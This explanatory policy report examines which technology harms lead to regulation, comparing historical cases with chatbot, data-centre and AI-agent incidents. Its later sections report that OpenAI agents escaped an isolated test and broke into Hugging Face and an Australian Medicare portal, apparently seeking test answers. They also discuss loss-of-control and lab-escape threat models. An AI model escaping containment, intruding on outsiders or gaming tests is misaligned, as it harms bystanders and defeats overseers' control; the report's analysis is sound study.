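Schiff's research suggests that social harms had little influence on early federal plans for AI. He analysed 63 government documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 and found that the events and statistics used to justify action were overwhelmingly about the economy and rivalry with other countries. The documents often mentioned ethics, but seldom made specific proposals to address concerns such as inequality.

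*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compares 4.9 million Twitter posts about AI by members of the public with 1,477 by members of Congress, from 2017 to 2019. When the public posted more about AI, Congress tended to do so soon afterwards. This held for AI in general and for its economic promise, but not for its ethical risks. Ethics appeared in 28% of Congress's posts on AI and only 5% of the public's, so on this measure politicians were more concerned about it. Twitter users are not typical voters, and one group's posting first doesn't prove that it influenced the other. Both studies end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they describe AI policy when few voters had knowingly used the technology or heard of anyone it had injured.

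### Fourteen cases compared

The table compares 14 harms on these features. The two new cases, the *Exxon Valdez* spill and the Tuskegee study, come from AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023). In the Tuskegee study, US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades without telling them they had it. The table omits thalidomide because it injured both users and bystanders.

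"Traceable" means people could link a particular injury to the product. "Hidden" means someone who knew of the danger kept it from the victims. "Ready" means officials already had the power to act or a proposal to adopt.

| Harm | Victims | Child or named victim | Traceable | Hidden | Ready | Strong opposition | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Misled users | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Approval before sale, 8 months |
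| Tuskegee study, exposed 1972 | Misled research subjects | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Review boards for research, 2 years |
| Vioxx, 2004 | Misled users | No | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | More monitoring, 3 years |
| Self-harm material, 2017 | Child users | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | British duties to protect children, almost 6 years |
| Cigarettes, 1964 report | Smokers | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Warning labels, 18 months |
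| Riding without a helmet, 1967 | Adult users | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Helmet laws, many later repealed |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2016 | Adult user | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | Stronger warnings, 7 years |
| Cigarettes, 1986 report | Non-smokers | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Bans on place, over many years |
| Drink-driving, 1980 | Others on the road | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Drinking age of 21, 4 years |
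| Cars in cities, 1920s | Pedestrians | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Pressure on pedestrians to keep out of the way |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Coastal communities | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Double hulls for tankers, 17 months |
| Uber test car, 2018 | Pedestrian | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Testing suspended, 8 days |
| Faked nude images, 2023 | Schoolgirls | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | New crime and removal rule, 19 months |
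| Violence against the Rohingya, 2017 | Outsiders abroad | No | Partly | No | No | No bill to oppose | No comparable law |

Officials acted on all seven harms to users, and they restricted the product or its users after five of the seven harms to bystanders. Nothing in these cases suggests that harm to bystanders makes a response more likely.

Officials' responses differ more. Smokers, motorcyclists and Autopilot drivers, the three groups of adults who had at least some idea of the risk, got warnings or a rule that many states later dropped. Misled adults and children got stronger protection in three cases out of four, with Vioxx the exception. When officials acted for bystanders, they always imposed a restriction.

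Organised opposition to restriction could explain part of this pattern. All four harms without strong opponents led to restrictions, and three of the four had bystanders as victims. Among the nine with strong opponents, the three whose victims were adults with some idea of the risk led to no lasting restriction, while four of the other six did. The victim's position therefore still seems to matter after allowing for opposition, but coding a single case differently would noticeably change the results.

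Smokers are the hardest group to classify as consenting or not. Many had started as children, nicotine is addictive, and the companies hid what they knew. If smokers' consent was defective, the pattern implies that lawmakers should have done more in 1965 than require a warning label. Treating smokers as consenting adults makes them fit the pattern, but that judgement is too easy to make after seeing the result.

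The selection of cases is a more serious weakness. People remember the elixir because it changed the law, and harms that prompted no official response rarely become famous. The table therefore exaggerates how often officials respond to either kind of harm. Most of the cases are also American. A fairer test would start with every complaint that one regulator received over several years, and have researchers classify the victims as users or bystanders before learning what the regulator had done.

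### A revised rule

The evidence supports a narrower rule than the original hypothesis: who was harmed affects the kind of regulation more than the chance that there is any. If adults knew the main risk and could have avoided it, governments tend to inform them, and any stricter rule is vulnerable to repeal. If the victims were children, were misled or never chose the technology, governments are readier to restrict it. Whether governments act at all depends more on how strong the opposition is, whether a proposal or the power to act is already in place, and whether people can recognise the harm.

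Legislators do find it easier to restrict people for the sake of others than for their own good, as the bystander hypothesis predicts. But drug laws and child safety laws make more sense if we distinguish people who accepted a risk from people who did not, rather than users from bystanders. The hypothesis also wrongly assumes that everyone will agree on who is a bystander. The motor industry showed that a determined campaign can change who people see as one.

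The same reasoning improves the claim about what form regulation takes. Second-hand smoke stops being a problem for diners if smokers go outside, so legislators could ban smoking in restaurants and leave cigarettes on sale. A poisonous medicine harms whoever swallows it, wherever they are, so regulators have to keep it off the market or control who gets it. Officials seem to choose the mildest rule that would keep unwilling people away from the danger. They often accept a warning as enough for adults who understand the danger.

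Seat-belt laws are still an exception to the rule, because they compel adults who know the risk. The treatment of smokers' children is another, because they never chose to breathe smoke at home and the law mostly doesn't protect them from it there. There would be serious reason to doubt the rule if such exceptions turned out to be common, with lawmakers often passing lasting bans to protect informed adults from themselves, or often requiring only warnings after harm to people who had no choice.

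## Which AI failures have led to laws and enforcement so far?

In the United States, harms to children who use chatbots and to people who live near data centres have led to more new laws than any other AI harms. The children are users and the neighbours are bystanders, but neither group freely accepted the risk, as the revised rule would predict. That rule came from older technologies, so AI is a new test of it, and some AI cases fit it badly.

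### Brennen's count

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 AI laws that American states enacted by July 1, plus 28 on data centres. Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots (AI systems designed to keep up a personal relationship with the user) or similar products.

The totals were similar a year earlier, at 121 and 27, but the subjects have changed. In 2025, only California and New York passed companion-chatbot laws. In 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control did. Meanwhile, broad laws against discrimination by software almost disappeared.

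States have passed more laws since July. Hawaii's governor signed a companion-chatbot bill that was on his desk in June, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 bills to protect children online on September 10. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a summary of the year for a technology trade association, reports that nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 considered AI bills, but gives no new total. Counts of chatbot laws also depend on definitions. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists 12 states by September, including the two from 2025. Nine of the 12 laws don't take effect until 2027, so there is little evidence yet of what they achieve.

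Brennen offers a rival explanation for the change of subject, unrelated to who was harmed. State legislators may simply have moved to subjects on which the federal government was less likely to challenge their laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025), lets the Attorney General sue states over AI laws she considers unconstitutional. The order also told officials to consider withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. But it listed some kinds of state law that the federal government should leave alone, including laws on child safety and data centres.

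The timing counts against this as a full explanation, because Newsom signed California's first companion-chatbot law two months before the order. Consumer protection laws also spread in 2026, though they had no exemption of their own. At least six new laws, in states as different as Iowa and Washington, restrict how health insurers use AI. The threat to broadband money had no obvious effect either. On July 1, states without a new AI law stood to lose more on average than states with one ($921 million against $742 million), but Brennen calculates that California's first AI law of the year would reverse the comparison. He adds that child safety and data centres would probably have attracted attention anyway.

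The order may have deterred some states from passing any AI law. Only 29 had enacted one by July, compared with 39 a year earlier, although ten of the other 21 were still in session. The order does more to explain why states didn't pass some laws than why they passed others.

### Teenagers and chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a character on Character.AI, a companion-chatbot service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats later that year, and in January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

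Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in them and had given him information about suicide. Both teenagers were users, but they were too young to give valid consent, and a parent of each later testified before the US Senate.

Garcia campaigned for California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, about 19 months after her son's death. The law requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if users might think it is, and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and the company must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for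 at least $1,000 per violation.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept a companion chatbot away from children if it could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. He objected that a restriction this broad could amount to a ban. Legislators had wanted to treat chatbots roughly as Australia treats social media, but Newsom chose something closer to a safety standard.

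Most of the 2026 laws follow SB 243. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), every 2026 law requires companies to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to direct anyone who mentions suicide or self-harm to a source of help. For minors, most states also prohibit sexual content, romantic role-play, emotional manipulation and claims to be human. The revised rule predicts this split, in which lawmakers restrict the product itself for children but require only reminders and crisis referrals for adults. Because the split appears within a single statute, many of the differences that spoil comparisons between technologies are absent.

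The laws are weaker than the split suggests. Some apply their protections for children only if the company knows, or should reasonably believe, that the user is under age. Most exempt virtual assistants, customer-service programs and tools for work, so whether they cover a general-purpose chatbot depends on how each state words its definition. The exemptions could matter for ChatGPT, which Raine used before he died, because OpenAI sells it as an assistant rather than a companion.

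California went further in September 2026 with a law named after Raine. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law limits how long minors may spend with a chatbot and requires companies to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act may be liable. OpenAI supported the law. On the same day, Newsom signed a harsher social media law that requires platforms to stop offering under-16s features such as infinite scroll or keep them off entirely. Both laws protect much the same teenagers, so the fact that they are users can't explain why chatbot companies got the milder law. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI was willing to bargain.

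These laws came much faster than Britain's Online Safety Act, which passed almost six years after Molly Russell's death. State legislators had already spent years arguing about social media, and they could reuse terms from that debate, such as age checks, parental controls and addictive design. It also helped that chatbots write their own messages, so the companies that make them have to defend that output, whereas a social media platform can say that its users wrote the harmful posts.

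Congress has been slower. By late August 2026, two chatbot bills had passed a Senate committee and a third had passed the House, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026).

States have also gone to court under laws they already had. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued separately on October 14. Their main allegation is that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleged that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans (Newsroom America,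 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*), although their party's president has spent a year trying to limit state regulation of AI.

A charge of deception lets the states protect adults without telling them what to use. It treats them as misled customers, much as Congress came to treat people who took the elixir. Some of the states also want courts to restrict self-improving AI models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That demand has little to do with teenagers in distress, so if a court granted it, anger over a familiar kind of injury would have led to a restriction meant for a much less familiar danger.

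### Grok in January 2026

Officials responded within days when people began using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress strangers in photographs. In late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to show her in a bikini or wearing less, and Grok would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

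On Friday, January 2, French ministers referred the images to prosecutors, and India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to act. On Monday, January 5, Britain's Ofcom contacted X and gave it until that Friday to explain. On the 9th, X limited the feature in public replies to paying subscribers, which the British government called insulting to victims. Indonesia blocked Grok on the 10th, and Malaysia followed on the 11th. Ofcom opened a formal inquiry under the Online Safety Act on the 12th. The next day, the US Senate passed its bill to let victims sue over such images. On the 14th, California's attorney general began investigating, and X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

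The company conceded nine days after Ofcom first contacted it. The European Commission opened its own inquiry on January 26. The two Asian governments that had blocked access restored it within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards.

New law came more slowly, and much of it had already been passed. In February Britain brought into force a 2025 law that made it an offence to create intimate images of adults without their consent, and the government promised to ban tools designed to undress people in images. In March the European Parliament voted to add such tools to the AI practices that the EU bans outright. The same month an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop producing such images of people in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act already covered these images, but its removal rule did not apply until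 May.

This is the best AI evidence for the original bystander hypothesis. The victims had only appeared in a photograph, and governments on three continents acted in under two weeks. They could act this quickly partly because they already had the power to. Ofcom had a statute to enforce, and Indonesia and Malaysia could order a block without passing a law. Congress took 19 months to pass a law after the similar school cases of 2023.

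Grok's maker was also easier to blame than the makers of earlier undressing tools. Users still intended the harm, but the company's own chatbot produced the pictures and published them on its own network, where anyone could see it happen.

### Killers who had used a chatbot

The response has been much weaker when a user harms bystanders after talking to a chatbot. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing himself and injuring seven people. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives. That August a man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusion that she was plotting against him.

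The worst case was in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026, most of them at a school. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account the previous June because of messages about violence. Its staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan.

British Columbia announced in July that it would sue OpenAI and filed its case in California on September 21, more than seven months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The province claims that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the deaths (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The attorney general, Niki Sharma, also complained that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s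 chat history*) and called for strong national safeguards on AI (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*).

The people killed at Tumbler Ridge were mostly children, their names were public, and none of them had chosen any risk. Both versions of the hypothesis would predict a fast and severe response against the product. However, California and other states acted sooner and more firmly to protect users than to protect bystanders. All of the companion-chatbot laws that MultiState compared require companies to respond when a user mentions suicide, but only Connecticut's and Rhode Island's also cover threats against other people.

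Timing explains some of this imbalance, since many state bills were well advanced when the shooting happened. A more lasting reason is that a person fired the gun, so the public already has someone to blame, as it did when a human and a machine shared control of a car. In a suicide there is no separate attacker, so attention goes to the chatbot.

The obvious way to protect strangers is also harder to accept than showing users a hotline number. A company would have to read private conversations and report some of them to the police, and it would sometimes report people who were only angry or writing fiction. Privacy advocates have a strong argument against this monitoring but hardly any against a hotline number, which places no burden on the user.

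### Data centres

A data centre that pushes up its neighbours' electricity bills is working as its owner intended, unlike a chatbot that fails. But many people who have no interest in AI now encounter it through such data centres, and opposition to them has united voters who agree on little else.

Brennen writes that for 15 years state laws on data centres did little except give them tax breaks. In 2026, both Republican and Democratic states began to restrict them. Oklahoma required electric companies to charge large customers for the costs of serving them, including costs that remain if the customer leaves. Alabama's utility regulator must now review contracts for very large electricity users, and Idaho limited where data centres can buy water for cooling. Washington and Maine cut back tax exemptions. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium on new data centres, but the governor vetoed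 it. New York's legislature passed one that was awaiting the governor's decision in July. Dozens of cities had already imposed pauses, and a few had permanent bans.

In the local elections of November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every ballot measure about them. These results suggest that a harm spread thinly over many people can still make them angry enough to act. One data centre adds little to any household's electricity bill, but the bill arrives every month and the building is visible from the road, so people know that they are exposed and to what. The same was true of second-hand smoke, but it isn't true of antibiotic resistance. People who object to the noise and people who object to their bills can also vote for the same measure.

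The remedy also resembles a smoking ban. Residents who keep a data centre out of their town can still use ChatGPT, which will run on computers elsewhere, just as a smoker can step outside. Some voters gave up jobs and tax revenue, but none lost a product they enjoyed. Towns already controlled land use, so they needed no new power or regulator. A state that wanted to restrict the models themselves would have neither advantage.

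### Why did Colorado cut back its law?

Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination protected a group of outsiders whom legislators should favour under the revised rule. If an employer, lender, landlord or insurer used AI to help make an important decision, both that business and the software's developer had to take reasonable care to avoid unlawful discrimination.

The law never took effect in its original form. Governor Jared Polis publicly voiced reservations when he signed it, businesses lobbied hard against it, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. Trump then singled it out in an executive order, claiming that it might force AI models to produce false results. In 2026 Colorado's legislators cut the law back substantially. Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of such broad protection across the country.

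Federal pressure doesn't fully explain Colorado's retreat, which began four months before the order. Discrimination by software is also unusually hard to notice. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and was rejected every time. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, so he suspected that no human had read his application. He sued under civil rights laws that long predate AI, and in May 2025 a federal judge let his age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Most rejected applicants don't get a clue like the timing of that rejection. They also can't compare themselves with the people who were hired, and bias can be detected only when somebody analyses thousands of decisions together.

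Existing law also weakens the case for a new one. A business is already liable if it discriminates by race, sex or age, whether or not it uses software, so opponents could describe Colorado's law as paperwork added to an existing ban. Supporters can reasonably answer that a right to sue is of little use to people who can't tell they have been wronged. But that argument is harder to get across at a hearing than a parent's account of a child's death.

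States still protect some outsiders. New laws on health insurers protect patients whose insurers use AI to refuse treatment, and these patients are as much outsiders as job applicants are. A patient in this situation receives a refusal, knows what she has lost and has a doctor who may take her side. Connecticut and Nebraska have also limited the use of AI to charge shoppers different prices. Legislators seem to have moved from a broad principle to regulating particular transactions that voters recognise and resent.

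### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into the computer systems of bystanders, organisations that had no part in the company's work. One was Hugging Face, a company whose website AI developers use to share models and data. The agents also broke into an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody was physically hurt in either case.

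About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days in July, according to California's legal complaint. They had escaped from an OpenAI test that was meant to be isolated. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21 and said it had not affected customer data. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently in search of answers to the test.

In the Australian intrusion, a single agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into the Medicare portal on June 19, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the later events from emails and texts that the government released. OpenAI had a record of the incident by August 12 but didn't tell the agency that runs the portal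 until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident about a week later.

After the Hugging Face attack, some advocates of AI regulation argued that it had moved few people because one AI company's software had broken into another AI company, which sounded to most of the public like the industry's own problem. They argued that if the agents had entered a government agency, a hospital or an airport, people would have felt the harm and demanded strict rules on reporting and liability. The Medicare intrusion comes close to testing this argument, because it involved the same developer within a few weeks and the kind of victim the advocates had described.

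Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, and he raised the intrusion in a speech to the United Nations (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). He said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Seven weeks later he announced a new AI safety regulator. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the regulator would enforce binding standards on every company that offers the most advanced models in Australia. Companies would have to keep their systems secure throughout development, manage serious risks and quickly tell the government when a model acts against its developer's intentions.

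The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. One was to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent" harm, which would apply to a company that develops a harmful AI model and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the direct effects of the intrusion minor. The intrusion involved a few pages of health statistics that have since become public, but it led to a more ambitious plan than the deaths at Tumbler Ridge have so far.

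California's response to the Hugging Face attack is evidence against the argument, because an attack on an AI company was enough to bring serious official action. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued on November 16, just under four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to. The state is also seeking a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

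One of Bonta's two main legal claims is public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a whole community shares. He argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and the public. This in effect replaces Hugging Face, the actual victim, with the public, a more sympathetic one. His other claim is that OpenAI misled people about safety. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had disclosed only 27. OpenAI answers that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

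The comparison has other weaknesses as a test. Australia's government was itself the victim, so the people who write the laws had been personally embarrassed. OpenAI's delay was a further grievance, and Albanese complained about it to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Ministers were already planning AI legislation for 2027, and according to Information Age the intrusion merely gave "more fuel" to those plans. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported in September that this legislation might include a duty to report breaches. Australia had also been quick to regulate online platforms well before an agent entered the Medicare portal. And it learned of its own case after the Hugging Face incident had shown that such intrusions could happen, so both may have influenced its response.

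The advocates were probably right that how much ordinary people care depends on who is harmed, but wrong if they meant that officials would do nothing. An attorney general with broad consumer protection powers can act without waiting for public anger, but a legislature usually has to wait, and Australia's plans still have to pass Parliament.

### Responses compared

Each delay starts at the event in the first column unless otherwise noted. A response counts as strong if officials blocked a product or stopped a project, moderate if they made binding rules about how a product works, and pending if it is still only a lawsuit or a plan.

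Harm to bystanders drew both the fastest response and some of the weakest, so the AI cases are no better evidence than the older ones that such harm reliably provokes a stronger response. A better predictor is whether authorities already had the powers they needed. Ofcom, the Asian governments and town councils used existing powers, while Canada and Australia found that they might not have the right ones. Visibility also helps explain why data centres met a stronger response than biased hiring software, although both harm people who never agreed to it.

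The revised rule fails most clearly in the Tumbler Ridge case. It predicts restrictions when the victims had no choice, but it doesn't account for cases where a human attacker comes between the product and the victim. British Columbia may still win in court, and Canada may pass a law, but users at risk of suicide got protections without waiting for a court ruling.

| Harm | Victims | Main response | Delay | Form | Strength |
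|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer's suicide, February 2024 | Child user | California's SB 243 | 19 months | Reminders, crisis procedures, limits on content for minors | Moderate |
| Adam Raine's suicide, April 2025 | Child user | California's 2026 chatbot law | 17 months | Time limits, alerts to parents, liability | Moderate |
| Grok's sexualised images, late December 2025 | Outsiders, mostly women, some children | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, inquiries in Britain and the EU | About two weeks to the first block | Temporary block, then safeguards and criminal law | Strong but brief |
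| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | Outsiders, mostly children | British Columbia's lawsuit | 7 months | Claim against OpenAI | Pending |
| Data centres | Neighbours and electricity customers | 28 state laws by July 2026, local bans and votes | No single starting event | Charges, reviews, moratoria | Moderate in states, strong in some towns |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Job applicants, borrowers, tenants, patients | Colorado's 2024 law | No single starting event; cut back after 2 years | Duty of reasonable care, later narrowed | Moderate on paper, then weaker |
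| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | An AI company and its customers | California's lawsuit | Almost 4 months from disclosure | Court orders and penalties sought | Pending |
| Medicare portal intrusion, June 2026 | A government agency | Australia's plan for a regulator | Almost 5 months; 7 weeks from public disclosure | Binding standards, penalties, possible new crime | Pending |

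## Are the failures that provoke regulation the ones that could do most damage?

Mostly they are not. The AI harms behind most of the recent laws, such as a teenager's suicide or a rise in a town's electricity bills, are serious for the people they affect but could not kill millions. Far fewer rules deal with the failures that could, and some of those might leave governments no time to respond. People who worry about such failures often hope for a warning shot first, an event short of catastrophe that alerts people to the larger danger.

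### Four kinds of catastrophe

A catastrophic failure is one that could kill very many people or cause an irreversible loss of human control. Researchers mostly discuss four kinds. Someone could use AI to make a pathogen that starts a pandemic. Attackers could use AI agents to shut down power, water or banking. A capable system could pursue goals that nobody gave it and stop people from correcting it or switching it off. Or a model could do serious damage from inside a laboratory before its release, for instance by escaping from a test or tampering with research on its own safety.

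| Failure | Who would suffer | Would people see it? | Could they trace it to AI? | Would there be time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided pandemic | Potentially everyone | Yes, within weeks | Perhaps never | Little, once it spreads |
| Attack on infrastructure | Everyone who depends on the service | Yes, within hours | Often, from the attack's speed or an AI company's records | Yes, unless many services fail at once |
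| Loss of control | Potentially everyone | Perhaps not until late, if the system hides what it is doing | Yes, once they notice | Possibly none |
| Failure inside a laboratory | The company and its neighbours online at first, then potentially everyone | Only staff, unless the company reports it | Yes, if the company keeps good records | The most, if the company stops and reports it |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives examples of large accidents that hit customers, such as a coding agent crashing a client's systems or a manufacturing defect causing a plane crash, and of others that hit outsiders, such as a reactor meltdown or a model that copies itself out of a test and commits several major cybercrimes. Seven months after the paper came out, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. The paper adds that insurance can reduce only accidents, because people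 can't insure themselves against harm they intend to cause. An insurer could therefore press a laboratory to contain its models, but could do little about a terrorist with a pathogen.

All four failures are extreme cases of imposed risk. Nobody outside the companies agreed to the risk. Even a willing chatbot user has not agreed to a higher chance of a pandemic, and giving up the chatbot would not protect her from one. Under the revised rule, we would therefore expect strict regulation. But nobody can name a victim before these failures happen, so no parent can testify about them and no photograph can have the effect that the picture of a six-year-old girl had in 1937.

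### Eight criteria for a warning shot

In 2026, researchers who want to halt the development of more powerful AI proposed eight criteria for a successful warning shot, meaning one that leads to restraints on AI development and not only to better defences. They applied the first seven to several imagined events, including a pandemic and an attack on infrastructure. They left out the eighth, whether a good policy is ready, because it depends more on advocates' preparation than on the event.

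| Criterion | What it requires | AI-aided pandemic | AI-driven attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Yes | Yes |
| Timely | It comes while people can still prevent something worse | Doubtful | Probably |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden | Its effects arrive fast enough to be a shared moment | Yes | Doubtful |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their beliefs | Yes | Doubtful |
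| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Doubtful | Probably |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Response availability | Advocates have a credible policy ready | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The main reason a pandemic might not provoke regulation of AI is that it would be hard to trace to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza began. Even if they proved that someone had made a new virus deliberately, they would still have to show that AI had helped. The AI company might have a record of the conversations, but many companies keep only those that their safeguards flag as dangerous. If the safeguards were too weak to stop the attacker, they may also have been too weak to flag him. He could also split the work among several accounts and models, or use a model that runs on his own computer.

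People might not turn against AI even if they knew it had helped cause a pandemic. Scientists would be using AI to look for vaccines and treatments, so the world would seem to need more of it. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. They have done little to stockpile protective equipment or clean the air in buildings, for example. A severe outbreak could also take up governments' attention while AI companies carried on with their work.

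Attacks on infrastructure are easier to trace, and they have already happened without AI. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little impression outside the security field. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated, so people seem to react more to disrupted routines than to technical skill.

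Such attacks are less likely to provoke regulation because people expect them. Experts have warned of them and films have depicted them for years, and the public may get used to them if they worsen gradually. They would most likely increase demand for AI, since defenders want the same tools as attackers. If a hostile government were responsible, the public would probably be angry with that government and forget about the software.

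### A missing criterion?

None of the eight criteria concerns who the victims are. This is reasonable for a pandemic, in which nearly everyone is a bystander. But the criteria count a warning shot as successful only if it leads to restraint, and in the older cases the form of regulation depended partly on whether the victims were users or bystanders. That distinction would probably also help predict whether a disaster leads to restrictions on AI or only to advice about using it safely.

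The response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting was weak, probably because a person had fired the gun. A pandemic or an attack on infrastructure would usually have a human culprit too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them (57%) to malicious actors. It also warns that it is often unclear whether to attribute an incident to the AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer.

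So a more useful ninth criterion would be whether anyone intended the harm. If nobody did, the developer is the obvious one to blame. Unfortunately, outsiders are least likely to see the failures that nobody intended, namely loss of control and laboratory accidents.

### Two mistakes about nuclear power

The history of nuclear power shows that governments can overreact or underreact to a near miss. On March 28, 1979, a cooling fault and operators' mistakes partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Almost no radiation escaped and nobody died at the time. But officials contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. About 140,000 people left their homes.

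After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, investigators found weaknesses, and the government improved operators' training and emergency plans. Before the end of the year, the industry set up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. These reforms were useful, but utilities also cancelled many planned reactors, and the federal regulator did not approve construction of another until 2012. The accident was only one cause, because orders had been falling since the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. Still, to the extent that fear of accidents kept coal plants running, it led to more deaths, since coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

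Soviet officials made the opposite mistake. In 1983 engineers starting up a reactor in Lithuania found that inserting its control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The designers told other plants about the fault but did not correct it. On April 26, 1986, it contributed to the explosion of a reactor of the same general type at Chernobyl, in Ukraine.

Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months and spread contamination across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. In September 1986, governments adopted two treaties, one requiring states to notify others of such accidents and one organising help. Three Mile Island had led to no treaty, although many governments studied it.

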